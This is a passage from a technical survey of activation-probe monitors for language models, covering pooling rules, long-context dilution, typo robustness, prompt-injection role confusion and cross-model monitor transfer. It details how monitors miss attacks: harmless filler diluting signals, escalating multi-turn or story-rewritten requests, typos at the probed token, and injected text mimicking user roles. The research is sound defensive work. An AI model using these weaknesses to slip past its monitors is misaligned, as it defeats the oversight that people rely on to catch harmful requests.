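Dardini and Calegari also found the strongest signals at middle depths, but those signals were highly redundant. When they blanked out a block of coordinates in one range of middle layers, ActMap's AUROC of 0.887 fell by only 0.003–0.013. Pooling neighbouring middle layers therefore seems safe for detecting factual errors, but the CLAP comparison suggests that pooling the entire depth is riskier.

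Monitors for other problems may depend more on depth, as the evaluation-awareness probe on Nemotron3-49B did. A plain average over all layers would dilute a signal that exists in only a few of them. For example, a signal of size 1 in three of 32 layers and absent elsewhere would shrink to about 0.09 in the average. A set encoder can avoid this because it processes each layer before pooling.

Information in the change from layer to layer is harder to preserve. LOTUS uses these changes directly, and a version that used only them came within 0.025 of the full version in all eight cases. But a version that used only the percentiles of the hidden states came within 0.008, so the changes add little for detecting factual errors. The experiments on ACT-ViT, CLAP, ActMap and LOTUS all concern incorrect or unsupported answers, so they don't show whether changes between layers matter for detecting deception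 or jailbreaks.

Suppose a refused request has refusal scores of 0, 1 and 3 at three successive layers, while a jailbreak that suppresses an early refusal signal has scores of 3, 1 and 0. The two sets of scores are identical, so a monitor that ignores order can't distinguish the prompts. Averaging the changes from layer to layer works here, but it discards everything between the first and last layers:

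$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}(h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell)=\frac{h_L-h_1}{L-1}$$

A designer can keep more information by using each pair of neighbouring layers as one element of a set. The refused request then gives the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 3), and the jailbreak gives (3, 1) and (1, 0). A set encoder can distinguish these two sets and still accept any number of layers. But in a model with twice as many layers, the change between neighbouring layers may be about half as large. A monitor for models of different depths should therefore pair layers that are a fixed fraction of the total depth apart.

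## Token position: what a monitor may ignore about where a signal occurs

A monitor should catch a harmful request whether it comes at the start, middle or end of a long text. But a monitor that ignores position entirely may not be able to tell whether a command came from the user or from a web page the model is reading.

### Moving a text and reordering it

With RoPE, attention scores depend on token positions only through the distances between them. An engineer could therefore number the first token 1,000 instead of 0, and shift all later numbers to match, without changing the attention weights, hidden states or outputs, apart from rounding. This is an exact symmetry, and most monitors respect it without any special design. A monitor that reads queries or keys after RoPE has rotated them does not, because each rotation depends on the token's position number.

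In practice, though, a text moves because someone puts other text in front of it, and adding that text isn't a symmetry. The causal mask only stops tokens from attending to later ones, so every token of the moved text can attend to the new text. Even irrelevant tokens take a share of the attention. Suppose a token's attention scores for three tokens are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the first a weight of 7.39/9.39, or 0.79. With ten more tokens in front, each with a score of 0, the original scores don't change, but the weight falls to 7.39/19.39, or 0.38.

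*LongGuard* (2026) measured this dilution in six guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler lengthened the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the deciding token's attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0–5.1. When copies of the unsafe passage replaced the filler, attention to the passage was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the drop was caused by the harmless text rather than the length itself.

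The first few tokens of a text also behave differently from the rest. *FocuSFT* (2026) notes that only these tokens are visible to all later ones, and that models learn to use them as attention sinks, which absorb attention when nothing else is relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a large attention weight on the first token therefore doesn't mean that its content matters. Massive activations also occur mostly at the first token, so a monitor that takes maxima over hidden states or attention maps should usually leave this token out.

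Reordering the tokens of a prompt produces a different prompt, so it is never an exact symmetry. A monitor that ignores only the order of the saved hidden states loses less information, because each hidden state can still carry information about earlier tokens, though not about later ones. The hidden state at "bomb" in "how to build a bomb shelter" is therefore the same as in any other prompt that starts with "how to build a bomb".

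### What each pooling rule ignores

A pooling rule combines the tokens of a text into one score. Let $s_j=w\cdot x_j+b$ be a linear probe's score for token $j$ of $n$. The common rules are:

| Rule | Score for the text | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | every hidden state except the last |
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_j s_j$ | the order of the hidden states |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | their order, and how many tokens have high scores |
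| Attention-weighted | $\sum_j a_j\,(v\cdot x_j)$, with $a_j=\mathrm{softmax}_j(q\cdot x_j)$ | their order |
| Running average | $\max_j e_j$, with $e_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)e_{j-1}$ | where a run of high scores occurs |
| Rolling mean | $\max_t\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}s_{t-k}$ | where a run of high scores occurs |

In the attention-weighted rule, the learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and the learned vector $v$ determines what it contributes. The running average starts at $e_0=0$. The rolling mean averages each window of $M$ neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

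The mean, maximum and attention-weighted rules give the same score for all $n!$ orderings of the hidden states. The running average and rolling mean respond to high scores that are close together, so they are invariant only to shifts, apart from effects at the edges of the text.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, train their probe with the mean over tokens but run it with a running average with $\alpha=0.5$, so a token's contribution halves with each new token. If token scores are independent, this running average removes only as much noise as a plain average of three tokens.

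### Twenty telling tokens among 10,000

Suppose the scores of ordinary tokens are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A harmful request contains 20 telling tokens in a row, whose scores have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A developer chooses thresholds that work for texts of 100 tokens and then runs the monitor on texts of 10,000:

| Rule | Threshold | Harmful texts caught, 100 tokens | Harmful texts caught, 10,000 tokens | False alarms, 100 tokens | False alarms, 10,000 tokens |
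|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Maximum | 4 | 97% | 98% | 0.3% | 27% |
| Rolling mean, 16 tokens | 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.001% |

The telling tokens raise the mean by 20 × 3/100 = 0.6 in the short text but by only 0.006 in the long one. Among harmless texts of 10,000 tokens, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is larger than this signal. Lowering the threshold would therefore not help much, and the AUROC is only 0.66.

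A monitor that uses the maximum score raises a false alarm if any ordinary token exceeds the threshold, and each has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of doing so. False alarms are therefore rare in a 100-token text, but a 10,000-token text has 100 times as many chances for one. Raising the threshold to 5 brings the false alarm rate on long texts back to 0.3%, but the monitor then catches only 37% of harmful long texts.

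Attention weighting also dilutes the signal in long texts. If each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, a harmful text of 100 tokens scores about 3.5 and a harmless one about 1. At 10,000 tokens, the harmful text's score falls to about 1.1. Concentrating the weights more strongly on high scores would reduce the dilution but make the rule behave more like the maximum.

The rolling mean does well here because the telling tokens are next to each other. If they were spread evenly through the long text, no window would contain more than one, and that one would raise the window's average by only 3/16, or about 0.19. Real token scores also aren't independent. A harmless passage about computer security may raise the scores of many neighbouring tokens, and averaging doesn't remove this error.

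### From short to long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues encountered both dilution and false alarms when they developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes and chose the thresholds on short prompts. They made the long test prompts by combining short requests with code from software repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They placed the harmful requests before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

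| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention-weighted | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.8% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

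MultiMax applies a small network to each hidden state, scores the result with several heads, takes each head's maximum over the text, and sums the maxima. Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

The mean, attention-weighted and MultiMax probes all ignore the order of the hidden states, so this symmetry can't explain why the first two miss long attacks while MultiMax raises false alarms. Their failures differ because they respond differently to additional harmless tokens. A designer therefore has to consider text length separately from order.

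Training the attention-weighted probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Rolling attention had a similar overall error without any long training prompts (2.64% versus 2.38%, on a weighted average of false alarms and misses). A suitable pooling rule can therefore replace some expensive training data. An automated search that started from an attention-weighted probe and tried about 2,500 designs also found ones similar to MultiMax.

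Rolling attention missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns, while the running average missed only 5%. For harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, the miss rates were 42% and 14%. However, the running average raised so many false alarms on harmless security conversations that it is impractical at that threshold. Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among their best designs, so the results favour a type of pooling rather than one specific probe.

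Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found similar effects in a Claude 3 model, with probes that detect requests for information about biological weapons. The mean probe did worse than the smallest language model they trained as a classifier, which takes 0.6% as much compute to run as the monitored model. The running-average probe's performance fell between that of classifiers that take 2% and 9% as much, although the probe itself takes almost no compute. The researchers attribute the mean probe's weakness to long prompts in which only a small fraction of the text is dangerous.

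### When the mean is good enough

On shorter texts, the mean can be one of the best choices. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of probe on hidden states from Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on other datasets. Attention weighting, the mean and a mean weighted by each token's own score did best, with only small differences between them. With little training data, the mean did best.

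McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the mean works here because almost every token helps show how much is at stake. The maximum did nearly as well only on a set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have revealed the stakes. The last token consistently did poorly.

The gap between the last token and other rules was smaller in a broader comparison. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on three models and 17 text properties, most of them stylistic, such as academic tone. Almost all the passages had 300–500 tokens. The best rule, which combines windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Many properties were either very easy or nearly impossible to detect, which reduces the average difference. For properties of medium difficulty, the best rule's advantage was 0.04–0.11. Changing how the probe's direction was found had a larger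 average effect (about 0.15) than changing the pooling rule (0.016).

A probe trained at one token position may not work reliably at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found directions at the last token and applied them to every token. Taking the maximum score across tokens did worse than using the last token's score in every comparison. Hidden states at other positions can have different averages and spreads, so the same weights may not separate the classes there. The study did not train a direction on all positions, which might have worked better. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found with ACT-ViT that the best single position also differs between language models.

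### Alarming words in harmless texts

Rules based on the highest score have trouble with technical vocabulary, because experts use many of the same words as people with harmful intentions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training so that a single misleading token cannot easily trigger a flag on a whole conversation. But their training objective still gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows.

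He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to require more evidence. They compute the same 16-token averages $\bar z_t$ and train on the mean of the eight highest:

$$z=\frac18\sum_{t\in T_8}\bar z_t$$

where $T_8$ contains the end positions of those eight windows. They also penalize uneven window scores in harmless conversations. They don't apply this penalty to harmful ones, where the evidence may legitimately come from separate passages.

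For conversations about chemical weapons, He and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve with false alarms on a logarithmic scale, which emphasizes low false-alarm rates. The table shows this measure, with 100% as the maximum:

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the highest windows | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Mean of the eight highest | 81.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
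| Mean of the eight highest, with penalty | 81.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and on Llama they are no larger than the variation between training runs. The formula doesn't require separate pieces of evidence, because the windows overlap. One token with a very high score belongs to 16 windows and can produce all eight of the highest-scoring ones. Selecting windows that don't overlap would be a stricter test. He and colleagues acknowledge that long expert conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

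### Typos at the position a probe reads

A monitor that reads only one token doesn't have to combine thousands of scores, but it depends heavily on that token. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured the effect of hitting a neighbouring key by mistake. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43–56° on average and barely changed its length. For comparison, hidden states at the end of two different prompts in Llama were 34.6° apart on average. The effect fell to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

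If a hidden state of length $R$ rotates by an angle $\theta$, its end point moves a distance of

$$2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

A rotation of 50° therefore moves it by about 0.85$R$. A linear probe's score changes by at most this distance times the length of $w$, and not at all if the movement is at right angles to $w$.

David and colleagues then trained probes on Llama to detect malicious messages, such as jailbreaks and scams. They tested them on messages with about three small errors each, including a typo in the last word and changed punctuation at the end. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a linear probe on the last token detected 97.4% of the original malicious messages but only 85.4% of those with errors. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer looking only at AUROC might miss the problem. The detection rate of a small neural network at the same position fell by 12.5 percentage points,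 slightly more than the linear probe's, so the extra flexibility did not help.

The next table shows the change in the share of malicious messages caught, in percentage points. In the second test, David and colleagues put a typo in every second word:

| What the probe reads | A few errors near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
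| All tokens, small network then mean | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, attention-weighted | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Any kind of pooling protects against errors in one place. When errors are everywhere, the full mean includes all the damaged tokens, while attention pooling and max pooling can favour tokens that still carry a clear signal.

A few typos are nearly a symmetry of the input, because the message keeps its meaning and the model usually gives an equivalent answer. Typos in every second word are not, since another language model judged only 50–76% of the responses equivalent to those without typos, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Sometimes the monitored model complied with a harmful request that it had refused without the typos. A monitor should still recognize the user's intention then, but it shouldn't ignore every change that the typos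 cause inside the model.

David and colleagues tested two remedies for the last-token probe. Training on messages with random errors raised the share of malicious messages caught to 93.8%. The better remedy adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the message. The probe reads the suffix's last token, where typos have little effect, and the server discards the suffix and generates its answer from the original message. With the suffix, the probe caught 99.3% of the original malicious messages and 98.7% of those with errors.

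The suffix also ends every text with the same words, so the probe always reads the same token in a similar context. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information. This should make the model more likely to collect the relevant information at the token the probe reads, and the method performed about as well as their running average.

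A suffix doesn't solve the larger problem of unfamiliar data. When David and colleagues left one dataset at a time out of training, the ordinary last-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious messages in the omitted dataset at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding the suffix raised this to 47.2%. These probe results all come from one layer of one model, although the rotation and its decay appeared in all three models.

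### When order carries the warning

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document, email or web page that a model will read. "Delete these files" may be a legitimate command from the user but an attack if it comes from a retrieved page. A monitor that ignores the source of each token can fail to tell the two apart.

Suppose a prompt consists of a user's message and a web page of equal length. For each token, the hidden state contains two features, one for "this is a command" and one for "this comes from a web page", each equal to 0 or 1:

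| | User's message | Web page | Mean of "command" | Mean of "web page" | Mean of their product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the command | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The page contains the command | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A linear probe that averages over tokens gives both prompts the same score. Multiplying the two features at each token before averaging separates the prompts, even though the monitor ignores the order of the hidden states. This works because each token's hidden state already encodes the token's source.

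Language models record something like the role each token belongs to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) placed identical texts inside the markers for five roles, including user, system and tool output. Linear probes then learned to predict the role from a token's hidden state. Because the texts were identical, the probes could not rely on the typical content of each role. But the study also found that injected text can take on the internal representation of the role it imitates. A product of features would then fail, because the command in the web page would look like one from the user.

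A developer can get the true source of each token from the software that assembles the prompt, then either give it to the monitor or pool the tokens from each source separately and compare the results. A mismatch between the true source and the source represented in the hidden state may be a warning sign. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) used this idea in an exploratory test. It measured how strongly the hidden states of untrusted text resembled those of a system message, averaged over up to 16 tokens. AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 for a Qwen and a Gemma model, so the signal is real but too weak to use alone.

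The order of a request and its response also matters. A list of ingredients may look harmless without the question it answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a system that classified prompts and responses separately with one that read each response together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the separate system and two in 226,000 attempts on the combined system. The combined system's rate was about half as high, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The classifiers were language models, not probes on hidden states, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude.

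A probe on the response gets some of this context automatically, because the language model processes the request before computing the response's hidden states. Such a probe can be causal, meaning that its score at token $t$ uses only the text up to $t$, so the monitor can stop a response before the model finishes it. But the training label usually describes the whole conversation, and the early part of a harmful conversation may be innocent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the training loss towards the tokens with the strongest evidence, so the probe can score the beginning as harmless and still flag the conversation later.

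The monitor's memory also has to be long enough to retain signals from earlier tokens. In a running average with $\alpha=0.5$, a token from ten positions earlier has a weight of only 0.0005. He et al. use $\alpha=0.1$, which raises this to 0.035, but a token from 100 positions earlier still has almost no weight. To detect a request that escalates over several turns, a monitor has to rely on what the language model's later hidden states retain about the earlier turns, or store a summary of each turn in order.

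## Moving a monitor to a model it was not trained on

A developer can move a monitor to a new language model by building it to ignore head positions and other arbitrary features, or by fitting a map from the new model's internal states to those of the old model. Both approaches work much better than applying the old monitor unchanged. It is less clear whether either beats training a new monitor on labelled texts the developer already has.

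### What ordinary monitors lose

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom et al., 2025) introduces CHARM, a monitor that turns attention maps into a graph. Each token is a node, with an edge to every earlier token it attends to with a weight above 0.05 in at least one head. Each edge lists the weights from all heads in a fixed order. In each round of message passing, a small network updates each token's numbers using the numbers on its edges to earlier tokens and on those tokens themselves. After the last round, another network turns each token's numbers into a score.

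Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM to find unsupported statements in Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about documents (the NQ dataset) and in its news summaries (CNN). They compared it with a linear probe on layer 24 and with Lookback Lens, an earlier detector. Lookback Lens computes one number per head, the lookback ratio, from the average attention $P$ to each prompt token and the average attention $R$ to each token of the response so far:

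$$\rho=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

A low ratio means the head attends mostly to the model's own words, which can be a sign of hallucination. Logistic regression combines the ratios of all heads.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues later trained the same three kinds of monitor on five language models and tested them on a sixth. The last column of the table shows the average AUROC over six choices of the new model:

| Monitor | Same model, NQ | Same model, CNN | New model |
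|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.481 |
| Linear probe | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.514 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.515 |

The last column comes from a different dataset, so the size of each drop is only approximate, but all three monitors score close to chance. Scores fall less when the texts change than when the model changes. When Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM on each of their two datasets and tested it on the other, still with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.641 and 0.655.

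### How LEMON ignores head positions

CHARM learns how to use the weight at each position in its list of heads, but a head's position has no fixed meaning. The correlation of 0.04 between the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B came from a single token, the word "Sunday" in an invented set of opening hours. Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 104 suitable tokens that both models had hallucinated. The correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

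The LEMON monitor keeps the graph but stores the numbers for each token and edge in a table with one row per layer and one column per head. It is designed to ignore cyclic shifts of the layers and any reordering of the heads within a layer, even if the reordering differs from layer to layer. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, these shifts and reorderings together form a group with about $10^{1135}$ members.

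The main building block is an update that is equivariant to this group. For a table $A$ with row sums $s_\ell=\sum_hA_{\ell,h}$, it computes

$$f(A)_{\ell,h}=u(s_1,\dots,s_L)_\ell+v(A_{\ell,1},\dots,A_{\ell,H})_h$$

The same function $v$ processes the heads of each layer and must be equivariant to reordering them. The function $u$ passes information between layers and must be equivariant to cyclic shifts.

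As an example, take two layers of two heads. Let $v$ subtract the layer's average from each head, and let $u$ give each layer the other layer's sum:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0.3+0.6&-0.3+0.6\\-0.1+0.8&0.1+0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.3\\0.7&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

If the heads in the first layer change places, the first row of the input becomes (0.1, 0.7) and the first row of the output becomes (0.3, 0.9). The second row stays the same. In LEMON, $u$ and $v$ are learned networks, and each cell of the table holds 16 numbers instead of one.

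LEMON processes a response in five steps:

1. It discards attention between prompt tokens and all weights below 0.1. It then merges the prompt into one node and each run of eight response tokens into another.
2. It fills the table for each edge with attention weights. The table for each node contains the attention that tokens pay to themselves and the probability the model gave to the chosen tokens.
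3. It applies one or two rounds of message passing. If $h_n$ is the table for node $n$ and $e_{m,n}$ the table for the edge from an earlier node $m$, each round computes
$$h_n\leftarrow f\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_n+\sum_m\,(h_m+e_{m,n})\Big)$$
where $\epsilon$ is a learned number.
4. A small transformer compares the nodes in order, separately for each cell of the table.
5. LEMON averages over all cells, and a final network turns the average into a score.

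The average in the last step makes the score invariant and allows one monitor to work on models with different numbers of layers and heads. Every step uses only the current and earlier nodes, so LEMON can score a response while the model is still generating it.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested a mixing version, which uses transformers for $u$ and $v$, and a per-cell version, which replaces the whole update with one small network that processes each cell separately. The per-cell version's score therefore depends on how many heads show a pattern but not on which ones.

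Both versions are invariant to more transformations than the group contains. Bar-Shalom and colleagues add position codes only along the token axis, so the mixing version's output stays the same under any reordering of the layers, not just cyclic shifts. The per-cell version's output also stays the same when heads are exchanged between layers.

### Results on held-out models

The main test uses RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers and business descriptions that language models wrote from supplied texts. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON to flag statements that the supplied text doesn't support, using five models, and tested it on a sixth. Each of the six models took a turn as the new one:

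| New model | Token probability | Lookback Lens with matched heads | LEMON, ordinary update | LEMON, no attention maps | LEMON, per-cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.613 | 0.565 | 0.647 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.542 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.575 | 0.583 | 0.671 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.630 | 0.662 |
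| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.663 |
| Average | 0.598 | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.645 | 0.694 |

Token probability needs no training. The version with an ordinary update replaces the equivariant update with a network that can treat each head position differently. The version without attention maps is a transformer that reads only the sequence of token probabilities.

The equivariant monitor and the one with the ordinary update share the same graphs, labels and training procedure, so comparing them gives the best evidence that respecting a symmetry improves generalization. The equivariant monitor did better on all six models, by 0.107 on average. The ordinary one did worse than the version that never saw an attention map, so on a new model, attention maps hurt the performance of a monitor that could rely on head positions.

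Attention maps account for about half of LEMON's lead over token probability. Learning from the sequence of probabilities raised the average from 0.598 to 0.645, and adding the attention maps then raised it to 0.694.

The experiment doesn't show that a monitor needs a special architecture, because none of the ablations trains the ordinary version on copies with randomly renumbered heads, which might teach it the same invariance. It also doesn't show that LEMON's exact group is the right one. The per-cell version ignores the most reorderings but did slightly better than the mixing version, which averaged 0.678. Preventing the monitor from relying on positions seems to be enough for detecting unsupported statements.

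### Were the rivals fair?

The hidden-state probe, which scored 0.514, was a weak baseline. It reads layer 24 of every model, which is 60% of the way through Llama-2-13B but 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. Bar-Shalom and colleagues padded the shorter hidden states with zeros to 5,120 coordinates and then reduced them all to 128 numbers, but did not align the coordinates, so a score near chance is expected. The result confirms that raw coordinates don't transfer, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain less transferable information than attention maps.

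Hidden states may contain information that attention maps lack, so a monitor that uses only attention maps may perform worse on some tasks. When Frasca and colleagues added layer-24 hidden states to CHARM on Mistral-7B, CHARM's AUROC rose from 0.704 to 0.778 on questions that test for gender bias and from 0.765 to 0.808 on arithmetic. Adding them lowered AUROC on NQ and CNN.

The competing head-matching method was also weaker than it could have been. It pairs layers by relative depth, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair heads with the closest average lookback ratios. For the new model, it calculates these averages from the single response that the monitor is scoring. A developer could instead run both models on thousands of unlabelled texts and compare full attention maps, as Bali and colleagues did. Even the crude single-response matching raised the average for Lookback Lens from 0.515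 to 0.571.

### What six models can show

Six models are enough to show that LEMON's advantage isn't specific to one of them, but not to measure its size precisely. The standard 95% confidence intervals for its average lead, calculated from the six per-model differences, are 0.005 to 0.186 over token probability and 0.053 to 0.160 over the ordinary update. The true uncertainty is larger because the six results are not independent.

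The six models come from three families, with two each from Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, so the training set always included a relative of the held-out model. In a second experiment that relied less on relatives, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the per-cell version on one model at a time and tested it on the other five, four of which belong to other families. It averaged 0.669, only 0.025 less than when trained on five models. Built-in symmetry seems to remove much of the need for a diverse training set.

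The source of the labels also differs between models. People labelled the responses of the Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, while another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled the rest. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 90 of the machine-labelled responses and found the labels mostly sound, though Qwen2.5-32B often flagged statements that the supplied text did support. LEMON's average lead over token probability was 0.137 on the three models with human labels and 0.054 on the others. Noisy labels could explain part of this gap, as could differences between the models.

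Even the higher AUROCs are low for a monitor that acts on its own. If its scores for good and bad passages were normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.694 would catch only about 5% of bad passages at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### New datasets and jailbreaks

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also applied the trained monitors, without changes, to ten combinations of new models and new datasets. In these datasets, models answer questions from memory instead of from a supplied text. The per-cell version averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probability. The choice of training models made little difference.

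This was a harder test of generalization, but each combination has only 53–100 responses, and token probability was the only baseline. Token probability scored 0.363 on one Pythia model, so reversing its scores would have given 0.637. LEMON's highest score was 0.794, on SmolLM2-1.7B. On Phi-4-mini it scored 0.551, below token probability's 0.597. Three of the ten models are versions of Mistral-7B, which was in the training set for five of the six monitors.

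In the jailbreak test, the monitor reads only the prompt and predicts whether the attack will succeed. All 3,000 harmful requests end with the same adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that makes some models more likely to comply, so detecting the suffix doesn't help. The monitor has to predict which requests a particular model will answer. The same requests succeeded about 8% of the time on the two Llama-2 models and 52% on Mistral-Nemo.

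The mixing version of LEMON averaged 0.650 on held-out models and the per-cell version averaged 0.633. The best competing method, which measures how much the last token attends to the instructions, averaged 0.585. The mixing version scored higher than that method on four models, by up to 0.217, and lower on both Qwen models, by up to 0.085. Because the results vary so much, six models are too few to establish an advantage. The mixing version did better than the per-cell version here, though this difference is also small. Relations between heads may therefore matter more for jailbreaks than for unsupported statements.

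### Running cost and a few labels

LEMON slows generation slightly. On Llama-2-13B, the per-cell version added 2.6 milliseconds per token, or 6%, and the mixing version added 8%. The monitor itself took 0.3 of the 2.6 milliseconds, and the rest was spent maintaining the graph and extracting the attention maps. Fast attention code never stores these maps, so the language model has to run slower code. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on a single example. Their percentages imply that the model took about 43 milliseconds per token without monitoring. On a server that takes 10 milliseconds per token, the same delay would add 26%.

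LEMON scores higher with a few labelled examples from the new model than it does zero-shot. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON with a second output that keeps one number per head instead of averaging them. They then froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to these numbers, using the labelled examples from the new model. With ten examples, the regression scored 0.022 higher than Lookback Lens trained on the same ten. With more examples, the two performed about equally.

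LEMON's advantage therefore fades once labels are available, as one would expect when a monitor serves a single frozen model.

It is hard to say exactly how far zero-shot scores fall below those of a monitor trained on the target model. CHARM's 0.75 on Llama-2-7B's own responses is higher than LEMON's zero-shot average of 0.694, but the datasets differ. On Llama-2-7B alone, LEMON's zero-shot score on summaries was 0.714, below CHARM's 0.754. Its zero-shot score on questions was 0.845, above CHARM's 0.748, but LEMON's questions may have been easier.

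### Aligning only what the probes can see

Lee and Kondor take the other approach and fit a map between the hidden states of two models. They argue that the map only has to reproduce what affects the scores of a chosen collection, or bank, of probes.

Suppose a bank has two probes, with weights (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both get the scores 2 and 1. They differ by (1, 0, −1), and moving a hidden state in that direction changes neither score. Lee and Kondor call what remains after removing all such directions the probe-visible quotient. They prove that if the banks of two models can produce the same set of scores on every input, an invertible linear map relates the visible parts of their hidden states. There may still be no linear map that relates the full hidden states.

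To transfer the probes, Lee and Kondor first train 11 of them on labelled texts with Qwen2.5-7B. They compute a matrix $V$ whose 11 columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probes' weights. They then run the old and new models on the same 21,000 or so unlabelled texts. If $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the resulting hidden states of the old and new models, ridge regression finds

$$M=\arg\min_M\sum_x\big\lVert M h_t(x)-V^\top h_s(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert M\rVert^2$$

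Finally, they apply each old probe to the reconstructed state $VMh_t$. The table shows the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B itself, on two new models and on a Qwen-7B with random weights. The last column is for a classifier that reads only the words of the text and uses no language model:

| Concept | Qwen-7B | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random weights | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
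| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 | not tested |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

Four of the five probes lost 0.07 or less when moved from Qwen to Mistral, although different companies made the two models. The jailbreaking probe lost 0.305. On the model with random weights, the probes stayed near chance for most concepts, so the map can't create a working monitor for an untrained model.

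These scores are much higher than LEMON's, but they come from an easier task. Toxicity and sentiment are properties of a text, so each text has the same label for both models. On jailbreaking and moderation, the words-only classifier, which needs no transfer, beat the transferred probes for both new models.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the choice of layers. In a test on Mistral, probes from Qwen's layer 7 averaged at most 0.629 over the five concepts, while probes from its last layer, 28, averaged 0.905–0.925. A developer needs labels from the new model to measure this difference directly.

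### Coverage and "silent failures"

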